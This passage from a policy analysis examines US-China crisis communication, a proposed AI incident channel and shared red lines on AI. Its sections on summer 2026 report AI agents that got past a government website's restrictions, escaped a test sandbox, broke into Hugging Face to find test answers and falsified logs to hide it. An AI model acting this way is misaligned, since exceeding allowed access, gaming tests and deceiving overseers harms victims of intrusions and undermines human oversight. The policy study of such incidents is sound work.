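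The Soviet system was also centralised and did not reward initiative, yet Kosygin sent repeated messages in 1967. Simon and Simon think the Politburo, the highest Soviet decision-making body, probably worked out most of them together. Using telegrams may have helped, since a committee cannot hold a telephone conversation.

Some Chinese scholars point to China's military weakness. Hu Bo of Peking University argues that China cannot be as open in building crisis mechanisms as the Soviet Union was, because the Soviet Union was roughly balanced with the United States and China is not. Wu Riqiang of Tsinghua University says that Beijing "prioritizes building its retaliatory capability over reassurance and risk reduction" and is highly secretive. A weaker state has reason to hide how many weapons it has and where they are, which is a good explanation for China's reluctance to exchange military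 data. Weakness is a less convincing explanation for unanswered calls, since a minister can take a call without revealing anything about missiles. The Soviet Union was also well behind the United States in long-range nuclear weapons when it signed the 1963 hotline agreement.

The last explanation is that Beijing puts politics first. Freeman and McFarland describe a Chinese view that the "root cause" of instability is Washington's failure to accept China's political system and respect its "core interests", and that hotlines distract from this. Ely Ratner, a Pentagon official under Biden, accused China of opening and closing channels to show whether it was pleased, which would make refusing a call a form of protest. Freeman and McFarland also cite a Chinese military idea of "effective control", in which a crisis can be an opportunity for gain, so calming it early may look like a loss.

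The political explanation covers the most cases, including suspensions that lasted long after any emergency. Beijing halted the maritime talks after Pelosi's visit and didn't resume them until Biden and Xi met in November 2023. Austin spoke to his counterpart again the next April (Robertson 2024, *Austin speaks with Chinese counterpart in latest reopening of talks*), but in November 2024 the Chinese minister refused to meet him (Robertson 2024, *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks*). The maritime talks still took place as planned that month, according to UDN. Meetings of less senior officers may be more likely to continue during a dispute because they attract little publicity, which makes cancelling them a weaker protest.

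Chinese opinion varies. Zhou Bo, a senior colonel, has held up the 1972 American-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea as a model for China and the United States. In September 2026 a commentator in Global Times defended a meeting between Chinese and American theater commanders in much the same terms an American official might use, writing, "Communication is not compromise, much less a concession" (*Taiwan region must understand signals from the China-US theater commanders' meeting*, 2026).

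### Military contacts in 2026

That commentary was about General Yang Zhibin, whose command covers Taiwan, and Admiral Samuel Paparo, who leads American forces in the region. They met at a conference in Canada around the start of September, the first contact at that level in two years. Later that month Beijing announced that the two militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The White House left the memorandum out of its own list of results.

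UDN reported that Beijing has not said whether the memorandum would create a new hotline, set procedures for the old ones or define which events call for consultation. People familiar with the talks told World Journal, a Chinese-language newspaper, that the two sides wanted contact between presidents, between ministers and between front-line commanders.

By mid-November the delay was on the American side, a reversal of the usual roles. China had proposed the memorandum and wanted it, but the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department disagreed about how much it should cover, according to a South China Morning Post report summarised by the Russian newspaper Kommersant. China's interest is evidence against the view that Beijing simply dislikes such mechanisms, and it fits Freeman and McFarland's view that Beijing likes negotiating them. It doesn't show whether a Chinese commander would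 use the memorandum during an incident.

The crisis communications working group met in Washington on 2 and 3 November and discussed "additional channels", according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). It was only the group's fourth meeting since October 2020, although the Pentagon calls the talks annual. The deputy director of a regional bureau led the Chinese delegation, and an official of that rank had little power to commit Beijing to anything in a crisis.

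The United States and China held military maritime safety talks in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). The talks began two days after Washington tightened its AI chip rules, so that dispute did not stop them, but they were planned well ahead and coincided with a friendly summit. None of the known contacts of 2026 was an urgent call that one side might have preferred to refuse.

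### Designing a line that someone answers

Several proposals are based on the idea that a telephone is the wrong tool. Freeman and McFarland support Ruhl's case for a text-only line, which is easier to protect from damage in a conflict and gives cautious leaders time to agree on their wording. Ruhl would also let recipients acknowledge a message without formally replying, so that a junior officer could confirm that a warning had arrived without committing the government to anything.

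A receipt would help because a sender who hears nothing cannot tell whether the leaders are thinking, the staff are afraid to pass the message on, or the line is broken. But a receipt doesn't guarantee an answer. The Chinese crew in 2016 acknowledged the Americans' messages and still kept the drone for the time being. If officials had to choose whether to send a receipt, they could withhold it as another form of protest. An automatic receipt would avoid this, but it would prove only that the message had arrived, not that anyone with authority had read it.

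Experts disagree about how often to use such a line. Chen would keep it for true emergencies, so that Beijing comes to see it as a legitimate last resort, not a way for Washington to escape blame. The Soviet experience gives this some support, because Soviet leaders treated the hotline as an ordinary diplomatic tool, and Simon and Simon worry that this weakened its value as a signal. Ruhl wants Washington and Beijing to build a shared habit of using hotlines, as Washington and Moscow did. Chen's view seems better suited to messages between leaders, because American holiday greetings got polite answers for years but didn't help get serious calls answered. Technical staff could still test the equipment regularly.

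The people working on the problem also need a direct line of their own. If two presidents can exchange messages in minutes while their negotiators wait hours for instructions, as in 1967, the leaders may agree to something that nobody can carry out in time.

Freeman and McFarland recommend supplementing hotlines with quiet, regular talks like those American and Chinese diplomats held from the 1950s until 1971, while the two governments did not recognise each other. They also suggest a non-political American coordinator who would stay in post when presidents change, and more support for Track II meetings, such as those between retired generals and admirals. These channels are slow, but Beijing has less to gain from cutting them off.

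Researchers applied such ideas to AI before the two governments did. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) puts crisis hotlines first on a list of measures from a workshop of AI companies and academics. Ruhl proposed either a new line for AI or an explicit agreement to discuss AI incidents on existing ones. His model was the 1971 agreement in which Washington and Moscow agreed to tell each other about nuclear weapons accidents over their hotline. By then both sides had shown that they would use the line and answer it.

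## What is an AI incident, and could the new channel handle one?

When Washington and Moscow agreed in 1971 to tell each other about nuclear weapons accidents, the two governments owned all the weapons. But an AI incident can begin inside a private company that doesn't notice it for weeks, as two did at OpenAI, the American maker of ChatGPT, in the summer before Trump and Xi agreed to set up their channel.

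### The intrusions of summer 2026

Both cases involved AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. On 18 June OpenAI was testing an agent by having it research public spending on medicine. When an Australian government website refused it some information, the agent got around the restrictions and reached internal files, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. OpenAI said the agent had seen aggregate health statistics and internal file names but no patient records, Outlook India's *Australia Says OpenAI Agent Hacked Government Health Portal, Accessed Health Data Files* reports. This may be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website, according to CNA's *Australia says OpenAI agent breached government health data portal* (2026).

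In July OpenAI tested the hacking ability of several of its models with some safeguards turned off. The models escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test. OpenAI (2026) called the episode unprecedented. *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that between 11 and 13 July the agents ran their own code inside Hugging Face's data-processing system and copied four private code repositories. VOA cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents took part and falsified logs to hide their activity.

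Robert Trager (2026), writing in *Foreign Affairs*, lists Anthropic, Google, Meta and China's Tencent among the other companies whose agents have broken into the companies' own systems or those of other businesses or governments. Planning therefore needs to cover incidents caused by Chinese agents as well as an American agent in a Chinese network.

Some experts object to calling the OpenAI agents rogue. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, said the system did what its testers had asked and cheated to do it (Stokel-Walker 2026, *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*). That is somewhat reassuring about the system's motive, but only someone who knows what the testers asked for can reach the same conclusion.

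### What the victim can see

When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it did not know which model powered the agent that had broken into its systems, or who was running it. Its engineers had already worked through more than 17,000 recorded events and established when the intruder arrived, which passwords and keys it took, and that it was an autonomous agent. The company reported the intrusion to law enforcement. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own side on 19 July and told Hugging Face the next day.

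So for at least four days the victim, despite its expertise, had good evidence of a sophisticated attack and none of an accident. The intruder had stolen credentials, spread through several internal systems over a weekend and hidden its tracks, as a spy would. The evidence that pointed to an accident was the agent's assigned task, which was in OpenAI's files. A government in the same position would have more reason for alarm.

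In 2015 the United States and China promised not to steal trade secrets "with the intent of providing competitive advantages" to their companies, but neither trusted the other to judge intent, as ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* points out. A claim that an AI system acted by accident raises the same problem. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, wrote that if AI agents entered sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

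Delay makes an innocent explanation harder to believe. OpenAI found the Australian breach 54 days after it happened, then waited another 30 days before emailing a public mailbox. Australia's signals intelligence agency learned of it five days later. The government of Australia, an American ally, directed its anger at the company, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive about the wait. If Beijing learned 84 days late that an American AI agent had been inside a Chinese government system, its officials would probably ask what Washington had known in the meantime.

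The most dangerous place for such an agent would be a network connected to nuclear forces. *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026) notes that ordinary military networks and nuclear command systems already overlap. If an agent strayed into a nuclear command system, the intrusion could look like the start of an attempt to disable a country's deterrent, whatever the agent's task had been.

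### Which events should count

Bessent wants the channel to carry prompt warnings of "serious incidents", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), but he did not say what makes an incident serious. Stephen Wu, an investor who spoke to AFP, asked whether the term covers a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that classes harm that has happened as an AI incident and harm that could happen as an AI hazard. A channel limited to incidents would exclude the warnings that might do the most good, such as news that an agent had escaped but not yet broken anything. But "hazard" can be applied very broadly. In May the monitor classed news that Washington and Beijing were discussing controls on AI as a hazard, because the discussion concerned plausible future harm (OECD's *US and China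 Discuss AI Controls to Prevent Cyberattack Risks* (2026)).

Paul Triolo, who advises companies on Chinese technology policy at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that one likely trigger for a message would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA he thinks the governments would concentrate on events that do grave physical or economic damage, such as an AI system accidentally attacking a hospital's network and forcing the hospital to close. Both were predicting what the governments would choose more than arguing for a rule.

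Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, distinguished accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She also said that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems, or similarly important infrastructure, should quickly reach both leaders.

Elmgren and Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, give a stricter definition in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, published in the Logogram newsletter after the May summit. They define an AI incident as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. They leave out slow problems, such as a model that gradually gets worse at its job.

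These thresholds give different answers for the likeliest candidates:

| Event | Triolo: an agent enters systems without permission | Chan: serious physical or economic harm | Elmgren and Koh: danger that needs an urgent, large-scale response |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent reads files on a government website | Yes | No | No |
| An agent shuts down a hospital network | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Criminals steal a frontier model and spread it | No | Only once someone does harm with it | Yes |
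| A military drone malfunctions near the rival's ships | No | Only if it causes damage | Only if the danger is large |
| Criminals use agents to attack a power grid | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The Australian breach passes only Triolo's test, and the same is probably true of the Hugging Face intrusion. Triolo's test would produce many trivial messages. OpenAI's review found several other cases in which its models had used exposed passwords to enter accounts on outside services, and a government might not want to notify Beijing of each one.

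A test based on damage has a worse flaw, because how much an agent breaks may have little to do with how much it frightens a government. An agent that quietly entered a Chinese naval network and changed nothing would not count as an incident under Chan's test, yet it would alarm Beijing more than a broken booking system would. Sisson handles this better by considering the kind of system involved. A workable threshold would probably cover serious harm anywhere and any entry into a short list of military and critical systems. The two governments would then have to agree on the list without telling each other which networks matter most.

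Sisson's division by cause makes sense for an inquiry afterwards, but in the first hours officials may not know which category they are in.

To report the theft of one of its most capable models, a government would have to admit the loss to a rival it might suspect of taking it. Elmgren and Koh's proposal covers only theft by third parties, which assumes that someone already knows who the thief is.

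Ruhl gives the example of an American drone that loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea. Ruhl thinks the US military might then want to tell China's military that it did not intend whatever the drone was doing. This case is closest to the nuclear accidents of 1971, since a government owns the drone and can quickly find out that it has failed.

Attacks by third parties are politically the easiest to discuss, since neither government has to admit to anything, but they may be the hardest to trace. Hugging Face could not tell whether its intruder was using a company's hosted model with the safeguards defeated or an open-weight model. China's best models are mostly open-weight, so criminals anywhere could download one and use it in an attack, and the developer might be unable to identify them.

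Another kind of failure doesn't fit any of the proposed tests well. According to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026), Washington and Beijing came close to war in the spring, during the American campaign against Iran, because of an intelligence report that AI had produced and that turned out to be false. The mistake happened inside one government, which would have little reason to tell its rival, and the rival would have no way to notice.

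### Two designs from the same institute

Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, the broader of the two IAPS proposals, proposes a standing dialogue to agree on definitions, exchange information routinely, set procedures for notifying each other, and review incidents afterwards. Appointed representatives would lead a coordinating group, and subgroups that include technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and people from industry would cover both military and civilian systems. The two countries would introduce the dialogue in phases. Existing defence channels, with some adaptation, would handle physical accidents involving military AI, such as the one involving Ruhl's drone.

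Godek and Elmgren take the format from the maritime safety talks that the two militaries began in 1998. They argue that Washington and Beijing can sustain a dialogue if it meets regularly, stays narrow and offers something to both. The maritime talks partly support this, since they have lasted for decades despite Beijing suspending them in 2022. They are a good model for settling definitions and reviewing past events, but they give little evidence of whether anyone would send an urgent message at night.

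Elmgren and Koh focus on urgent messages. They propose a voluntary channel for technical facts, kept in use between emergencies through routine exchanges. They want civilian agencies to run it because political disputes are especially likely to disrupt military contacts. On the American side, the State Department would lead with support from CAISI, the government's AI testing centre. On the Chinese side, the Foreign Ministry would work with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main AI regulator, or the CAC might lead. Elmgren and Koh propose three tiers of use, based on an industry group's distinction between sharing information, reporting an incident and responding to one.

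Neither pair of hosts matches the people who have run the talks so far, Bessent's Treasury and He Lifeng's trade team. No single American institution is clearly responsible for model testing, release decisions or diplomacy about AI risk, and China has a parallel problem, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Elmgren and Koh hope the CAC could pass messages to technical experts without first sending them up the political chain. Chinese officials have not handled earlier hotlines that way.

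Elmgren and Koh would also bar attribution (blaming someone for an incident) and the exchange of intelligence, which would keep accusations out of the channel. The ban would work well when a government reports its own accident, since it is naming itself. It works less well for a government that has suffered an intrusion and wants to know whose agent is responsible. They would send clearly hostile acts by states to other channels, but during an AI accident the victim may not know whether the act is hostile.

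The older model people mention most often is the pair of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers that Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in 1987. Staff there exchange short, standardised messages around the clock, and since 2013 their job has included cyber crises. Al-Sayed thinks the format would be useful for AI because it would force officials to work out technical and organisational details in advance. But the two governments were reporting on their own weapons, whereas private companies hold most of the facts about AI. She argues that copying the centres would be pointless unless governments also regulated the companies.

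No US federal law requires AI developers to report safety incidents, as Lizzi C. Lee and Simon Hedlin explain in their Delo essay *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*. The White House's voluntary accord with the companies sets no reporting deadline and does not require them to notify a regulator. Some states have gone further. California requires reports of critical safety incidents, including loss of control and the theft of a model's weights (the file of numbers that makes it work), and New York gives companies about 72 hours to report, according to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*.

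China requires rapid reporting of serious incidents, and in 2025 its national emergency plan put AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. Chinese officials have more power over companies than American officials do, but several agencies share that power. Lee and Hedlin add that many of the best technical experts work in private institutes that cannot demand to see a company's internal logs.

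Triolo says both governments would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report incidents. Elmgren and Koh agree that such systems matter but would start building the channel now, since waiting for them could take too long. OpenAI's conduct gives some support to both views. It told Hugging Face within a day of noticing the suspicious activity, though no federal rule required it to, but it didn't disclose what it knew about the Australian breach for 30 days. Without domestic rules, the channel would carry only what companies chose to tell their governments, which might still be better than having no channel.

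### A hypothetical weekend in Chengdu

Even if an accident met every proposed threshold, officials would still have to improvise at most steps. Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent that gathers data on drug prices. At 2 a.m. on a Saturday in July (2 p.m. on Friday in Washington), the agent is inside the network of a group of hospitals in Chengdu and makes a change that shuts down their patient records.

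Nurses notice the problem first, and doctors switch to paper. The company probably notices nothing, since OpenAI took about a week to spot the Hugging Face intrusion. By 3 a.m. the hospitals have told the authorities, because China's reporting rules cover serious incidents. They report a computer failure because nobody has reason to suspect an AI system yet.

By 8 a.m. investigators have found stolen passwords, thousands of rapid actions and connections from servers in the United States. They can prove what the intruder did to the hospitals' machines, but not which model it used, who owned it or why it was there. Someone must now decide whether the case belongs to the CAC, the police, the Ministry of State Security or the military, and there is no known rule for doing so. The choice could affect what the investigation concludes, since counter-intelligence officers would look for a spy where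 software engineers might look for a malfunction.

At 10 a.m. Beijing considers asking Washington. Bessent described a channel for warning the other side, which the country responsible for an accident would use. Neither government has said whether a victim may use it to ask a question. Asking would also reveal that the hospitals were vulnerable and that Chinese investigators had not identified the intruder. Beijing might prefer to stay silent and investigate, or to accuse Washington in public.

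If Beijing asks, the design by Elmgren and Koh would send the message from the Foreign Ministry or the CAC to the State Department and CAISI. No known rule names the office at either end. In this scenario it is late on Friday evening in Washington, so a message sent to the Treasury could sit unread. The defence telephone link would be no quicker, because it requires 48 hours' notice.

By 2 p.m. in Chengdu, 2 a.m. in Washington, an American official has read the message and must find out whose agent it was. Companies have no known duty to tell the government which tests they are running, so CAISI's staff start phoning the laboratories they work with. The companies may help, but no known federal rule sets a deadline for their answer.

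One company finds a match in its records at 10 p.m. in Chengdu, 20 hours after the failure, and shuts the agent down. Its lawyers worry about lawsuits, and its engineers worry about what else the agent touched. The company tells CAISI. Washington then has to decide who may approve an admission to Beijing and how certain they must be first, and no known rule covers either question. A message sent early might be wrong, but waiting would look like a cover-up. There is also no known published deadline for answering Beijing.

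The reply goes out at 2 a.m. on Sunday, a day after the failure. It gives the company's name, the agent's task and the minute the company shut the agent down. Chinese engineers can check part of this themselves. If the intruder's activity stopped at that minute and its other actions match the times in the company's records, the engineers have good evidence of where it came from.

Chinese officials have much weaker evidence that the incident was an accident. The task description and the agent's logs come from the company, and an attacker could have forged both. Even an honest company might hand over false records, because agents can alter their own logs, as they did in July. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI brought in outside reviewers, including the evaluation group METR and the security company CrowdStrike, but they are also American, and Beijing might not accept their findings.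 No known rule gives a neutral body the job of reviewing such incidents.

Stronger proof would require both sides to reveal more secrets. The company could let Chinese experts run the same test on the same model, but that would show them what an unreleased American system can do. It could name the software flaws the agent used, which the hospitals would need to know to fix them, but attackers might use the same flaws to enter other networks, some of them American. The Chinese side would have to share hospital logs that show how its networks fit together, how its investigators detect intruders and perhaps who the patients are. Hugging Face kept its attack data on its own machines for similar reasons. Triolo thinks the channel's durability will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information, and neither has published anything about that.

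The clearest American deadline for reporting an incident is in New York state law. If the law covered the company, and the company took the full 72 hours after finding the match, it would notify the state on Tuesday morning, nearly four days after the hospitals lost their records.

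## Do the two countries share any red lines on AI?

A red line is meant to prevent the kind of incident that officials would use an incident channel to manage. The United States and China share one fairly firm red line on AI, which is that humans must decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Since November they may also share a looser one about other military operations. The other red lines are proposals from scientists and analysts, or demands that one government makes of the other.

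A red line restrains people only if both sides can describe the forbidden act, detect it, and believe the other side will respond. Obama's line on chemical weapons in Syria was easy to describe, and United Nations inspectors confirmed that someone had used them, but the American response fell short of the warning.

Countries often draw shared red lines according to which violations they can detect. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, where they could detect them from far away. They left out underground tests because a small one could be mistaken for an earthquake, and the Soviet Union would not accept enough inspections to settle the doubtful cases.

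If one state breaks a shared limit, the other usually stops observing it too. The threat of this response is credible, but it deters only breaches the other state would detect, and rules about software are easy to break in secret.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

The United States and China share one firm red line on AI, which is that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi affirmed the need for this in Lima on 16 November 2024, and both governments included it in their written accounts of the meeting. The United States had already adopted the rule for its own forces in 2022, so only China's agreement was new.

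The line is easy to describe because either a person decides to launch or a machine does. Thomas Schelling, the nuclear strategist who had suggested a Moscow hotline, argued that limits in war hold best at natural breaks like this one. Two armies can keep to a ban on poison gas more easily than to a rule that allows a small amount.

But the Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It does not stop either military from using AI to analyze satellite images, judge whether missiles are on their way and recommend a response. A president with ten minutes to act on an AI warning would still make the decision, but might have too little time to exercise much judgment.

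Neither government can verify that the other is keeping the promise, and neither has said how it would respond to a breach. The promise will probably hold anyway, because few leaders want a machine to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. A leader who fears dying before he can give the order may feel differently. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system that could pass launch orders to its missiles if an American strike had killed the leadership, although a human crew stayed in the chain. China has far fewer nuclear weapons than the United States and worries about losing them in a first strike, so its leaders could face the same temptation.

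### What Bessent announced after Shenzhen

The looser line comes from Treasury Secretary Bessent's CNBC interview on 20 November, the day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he described the understanding in three ways that would forbid different things.

| Bessent's words | What they would cover |
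|---|---|
| "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" | Every military decision, large or small |
| "SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" | Major actions only, but from start to finish |
| "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" | Major operations only, and only when they begin |

Taken literally, the broadest version would cover weapons that both navies depend on. Warships carry guns that can detect and shoot down an incoming missile automatically, because a sailor would be too slow. If AI ran such a gun, a human could not take part in each decision to fire. Neither navy is likely to give up these guns, so the two leaders probably meant something closer to the narrower versions.

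Those versions depend on the word "major", which neither government has defined. A ground invasion is clearly major, but it is unclear whether a cyberattack that blacks out a city without killing anyone is, or a drone swarm that sinks one patrol boat. Cyberattacks and drone swarms are also the operations in which a commander would gain most from letting AI act alone, because speed and numbers matter so much in them.

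Human involvement is just as open to interpretation. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report, asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation once or would have to confirm each strike. The answer matters in fast campaigns such as the American one against Iran this year. Anthropic's Claude models reportedly helped with targeting that enabled strikes on more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. One person approving each target in turn, without sleep, would have had less than 90 seconds per target. Many people may have shared the work, but if a single order to begin counts as human involvement, a campaign would comply even if nobody looked at the individual targets.

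Each government has older policy language that leaves it room to use autonomous weapons. Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which lets the Pentagon decide what is appropriate. In 2018 China told a United Nations meeting that unacceptable weapons had several traits, including that nobody could stop them once they had started. Under that definition, a weapon that chooses its own targets would be acceptable if it had an off switch. An American commander who approved a list of targets and a Chinese commander who could press a stop button might both say that humans were in control.

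Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions must stay with humans, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations. A rule that only requires a person to be present does little to prevent this, because someone who always accepts the machine's advice would still satisfy it.

There is also some doubt about what Xi agreed to. Bessent was well placed to know, since he travelled with Trump, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. But he also had a reason to play up the understanding, since KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) describes a trip that led mostly to agreements to keep talking. Beijing's official account, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026),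 includes only Xi's general call for AI to stay under human control and doesn't mention its military use. Xi had said almost the same thing at the White House in September, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026).

Xi may have repeated his general principle and Bessent applied it to war, or Xi may have accepted a military rule that Beijing left out of its account. The first seems more likely, because Beijing published the nuclear promise in 2024 and would have had little reason to hide a vaguer one.

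Trump added to the confusion later on 20 November by telling reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. He gave no details, so he may have meant the military understanding, the incident channel or something new. The remark was a notable change of tone for a president who had opposed regulating AI.

### An old promise about nuclear war

Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin endorsed a written declaration in Shenzhen, published by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), but it does not mention AI. In one of its four points, the three presidents reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The other three points concern United Nations reform, fuel supplies and international courts.

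Croucher (2026) points out in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed on the same nuclear vow in 1985. The five oldest nuclear powers repeated it in January 2022, seven weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine and began making nuclear threats. The vow condemns an outcome nobody says they want and rules out no particular weapon, deployment or level of alert, so it is hard to say what would count as breaking it. Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'* adds that the promised dialogue has no deadline or format. The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, New START, expired in February.

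The three leaders could have repeated the Lima promise about human control, which would have extended it to Russia, the country that built Perimeter. The text is so short that the omission may mean little. But it means the clearest AI limit between the two governments is still a sentence from 2024 that Biden, not Trump, agreed to.

### Limits that scientists have proposed

Chinese and Western scientists have agreed on more than their governments have. At the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings that began in 2023, they called for red lines that would "mandate immediate termination of an AI system including all copies" (quoted in Wasil and Durgin, 2024, *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*). They also wanted developers to convince regulators, during training and before release, that their most advanced systems would not cross these lines.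 Signatories of the dialogues' 2024 statement included Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, HongJiang Zhang of the Beijing Academy of AI, and two of the best-known Western researchers worried about AI, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

At the 2024 meeting, in Beijing, the scientists set out five limits. Each has cases that are hard to judge.

| Proposed limit | A hard case |
|---|---|
| No AI system copies or improves itself without explicit human approval and help | A company approves the project once, and AI agents do nearly all the work |
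| No AI system unduly increases its own power or influence | An agent on a routine task uses passwords it found to enter other accounts |
| No AI system greatly helps anyone to design weapons of mass destruction | A chemistry model that helps drug makers could also help poisoners |
| No AI system can carry out cyberattacks alone that cause serious financial loss or similar harm | OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, without any known loss on that scale |
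| No AI system can consistently mislead its makers about whether it might cross the other lines | The same agents falsified logs, but in one episode |

Some of these acts would show up in a developer's own tests, so a regulator with access could see them. The scientists' proposed response is easier to carry out than retaliation against another state, because each government would switch off a system on its own territory. But a government would be hurting one of its own companies without knowing whether the rival would do the same. Washington would find this especially hard with the limit on self-improvement. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, an essay in the ChinaTalk newsletter, Qian counts AI that improves itself among the ways Americans hope to widen their lead over China.

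Chinese official policy has moved some way towards the scientists' position. A Chinese technical standard from 2024, which Wasil and Durgin translate, tells AI companies to treat with caution any model able to deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself. It also lists content that incites people to subvert state power among the main security risks, which no American regulator would accept as a shared line. Wasil and Durgin's collection is good evidence that senior figures in both countries describe the dangers in similar terms, but it doesn't show how many of their colleagues agree, because Wasil and Durgin looked for people who already acknowledged extreme risks.

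More than 200 public figures, including ten Nobel laureates, backed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the United Nations in September 2025. It asked governments to act on such ideas and reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026. With less than four weeks left, governments have not announced one. Beijing wants the United Nations to be the main forum for AI rules, while Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, so the two countries do not agree on where to negotiate.

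### Chinese capabilities that alarm Washington

Some American analysts want a different kind of red line, based on what China's AI can do. Daniel Remler, the former State Department official, argues for such lines in the June 2026 CNAS report. He says Washington pays too much attention to how many months China trails, because a Chinese model that can run a cyberattack by itself endangers Americans whether or not an American model is better. He writes that rankings cause "complacency when the U.S. lead grows and defeatism when the gap narrows".

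Remler's clearest threshold is for hacking. On CyBench, a set of cybersecurity exercises, the Chinese models he examined could handle straightforward tasks but needed human guidance to carry out complex, multi-step attacks. OpenAI's GPT-5 could do some of the work of a mid-level human operator by itself. Remler expected Chinese systems might reach that level during 2026. They would then be harder to stop than American ones, because no company can monitor or cut off an open-weight model running on someone else's machines.

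Chinese models have probably crossed that threshold already. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and in April CAISI measured an eight-month lag, which would put a leading Chinese model about level with GPT-5. Yet the British and American assessment of Kimi K3 in July compared its hacking ability with that of the newest leading models, and Remler thinks this sort of comparison misleads policymakers.

Under this approach, Washington would also not have to decide how large a lead over China is enough. Officials would only need to determine whether any Chinese model had a specified dangerous capability.

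A threshold in a think tank report serves more to warn Americans than to limit China. Remler's six recommendations cover testing, warnings and coordination among allies, including a government assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release. They set no penalty for crossing a threshold, so Beijing has no definite consequence to fear. Capabilities are also a poor basis for a shared red line. Chinese companies could stay below the hacking threshold only by giving up much of their progress in programming, because the two skills overlap. American companies passed that threshold more than a year ago, so Beijing would see a demand to stop there as an attempt to keep China behind.

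Remler does not seek Beijing's agreement. He calls those who want to cooperate with it on AI safety "willfully ignatorant" of how the Communist Party uses safety rules to exert state power. The Chinese standard's clause on subversion supports his claim about safety rules. It is weaker evidence against cooperating on a limit such as the one on nuclear weapons, which both leaders would want even if they agreed on nothing else.

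### The red lines Beijing states

At the same Lima meeting in 2024, Xi told Biden that China had four broad red lines: Taiwan, democracy and human rights, China's path and political system, and its right to development. None mentions AI. In Shenzhen, he made similar demands of Trump and Putin, asking the three powers to respect one another's sovereignty, territorial integrity and political systems, according to City News Service's *China, Russia and US Issue Peace Declaration*. He also asked them to talk before acting on major sensitive issues.

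AI now affects most of the items on the list. American limits on chips are meant to slow China's technological progress, and an official in Beijing could easily call that an attack on China's right to development. Chatbots bear on the political system. Remler reports that in 2023 Chinese military commentators worried that Western AI, trained on material that reflects Western political values, could subtly influence its users. Beijing might therefore consider it closer to a red line for an American company to release a chatbot that discusses Chinese politics freely than for the company's AI agent to read files on a government server.

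Remler writes that the Chinese Communist Party treats its core interests as nonnegotiable and unlimited in scope. That is a critic's description, but a right to development is broad enough to cover almost any trade dispute, and this breadth makes the red line less believable as a warning. China has answered American chip limits with trade measures, which it might have done without any red line.

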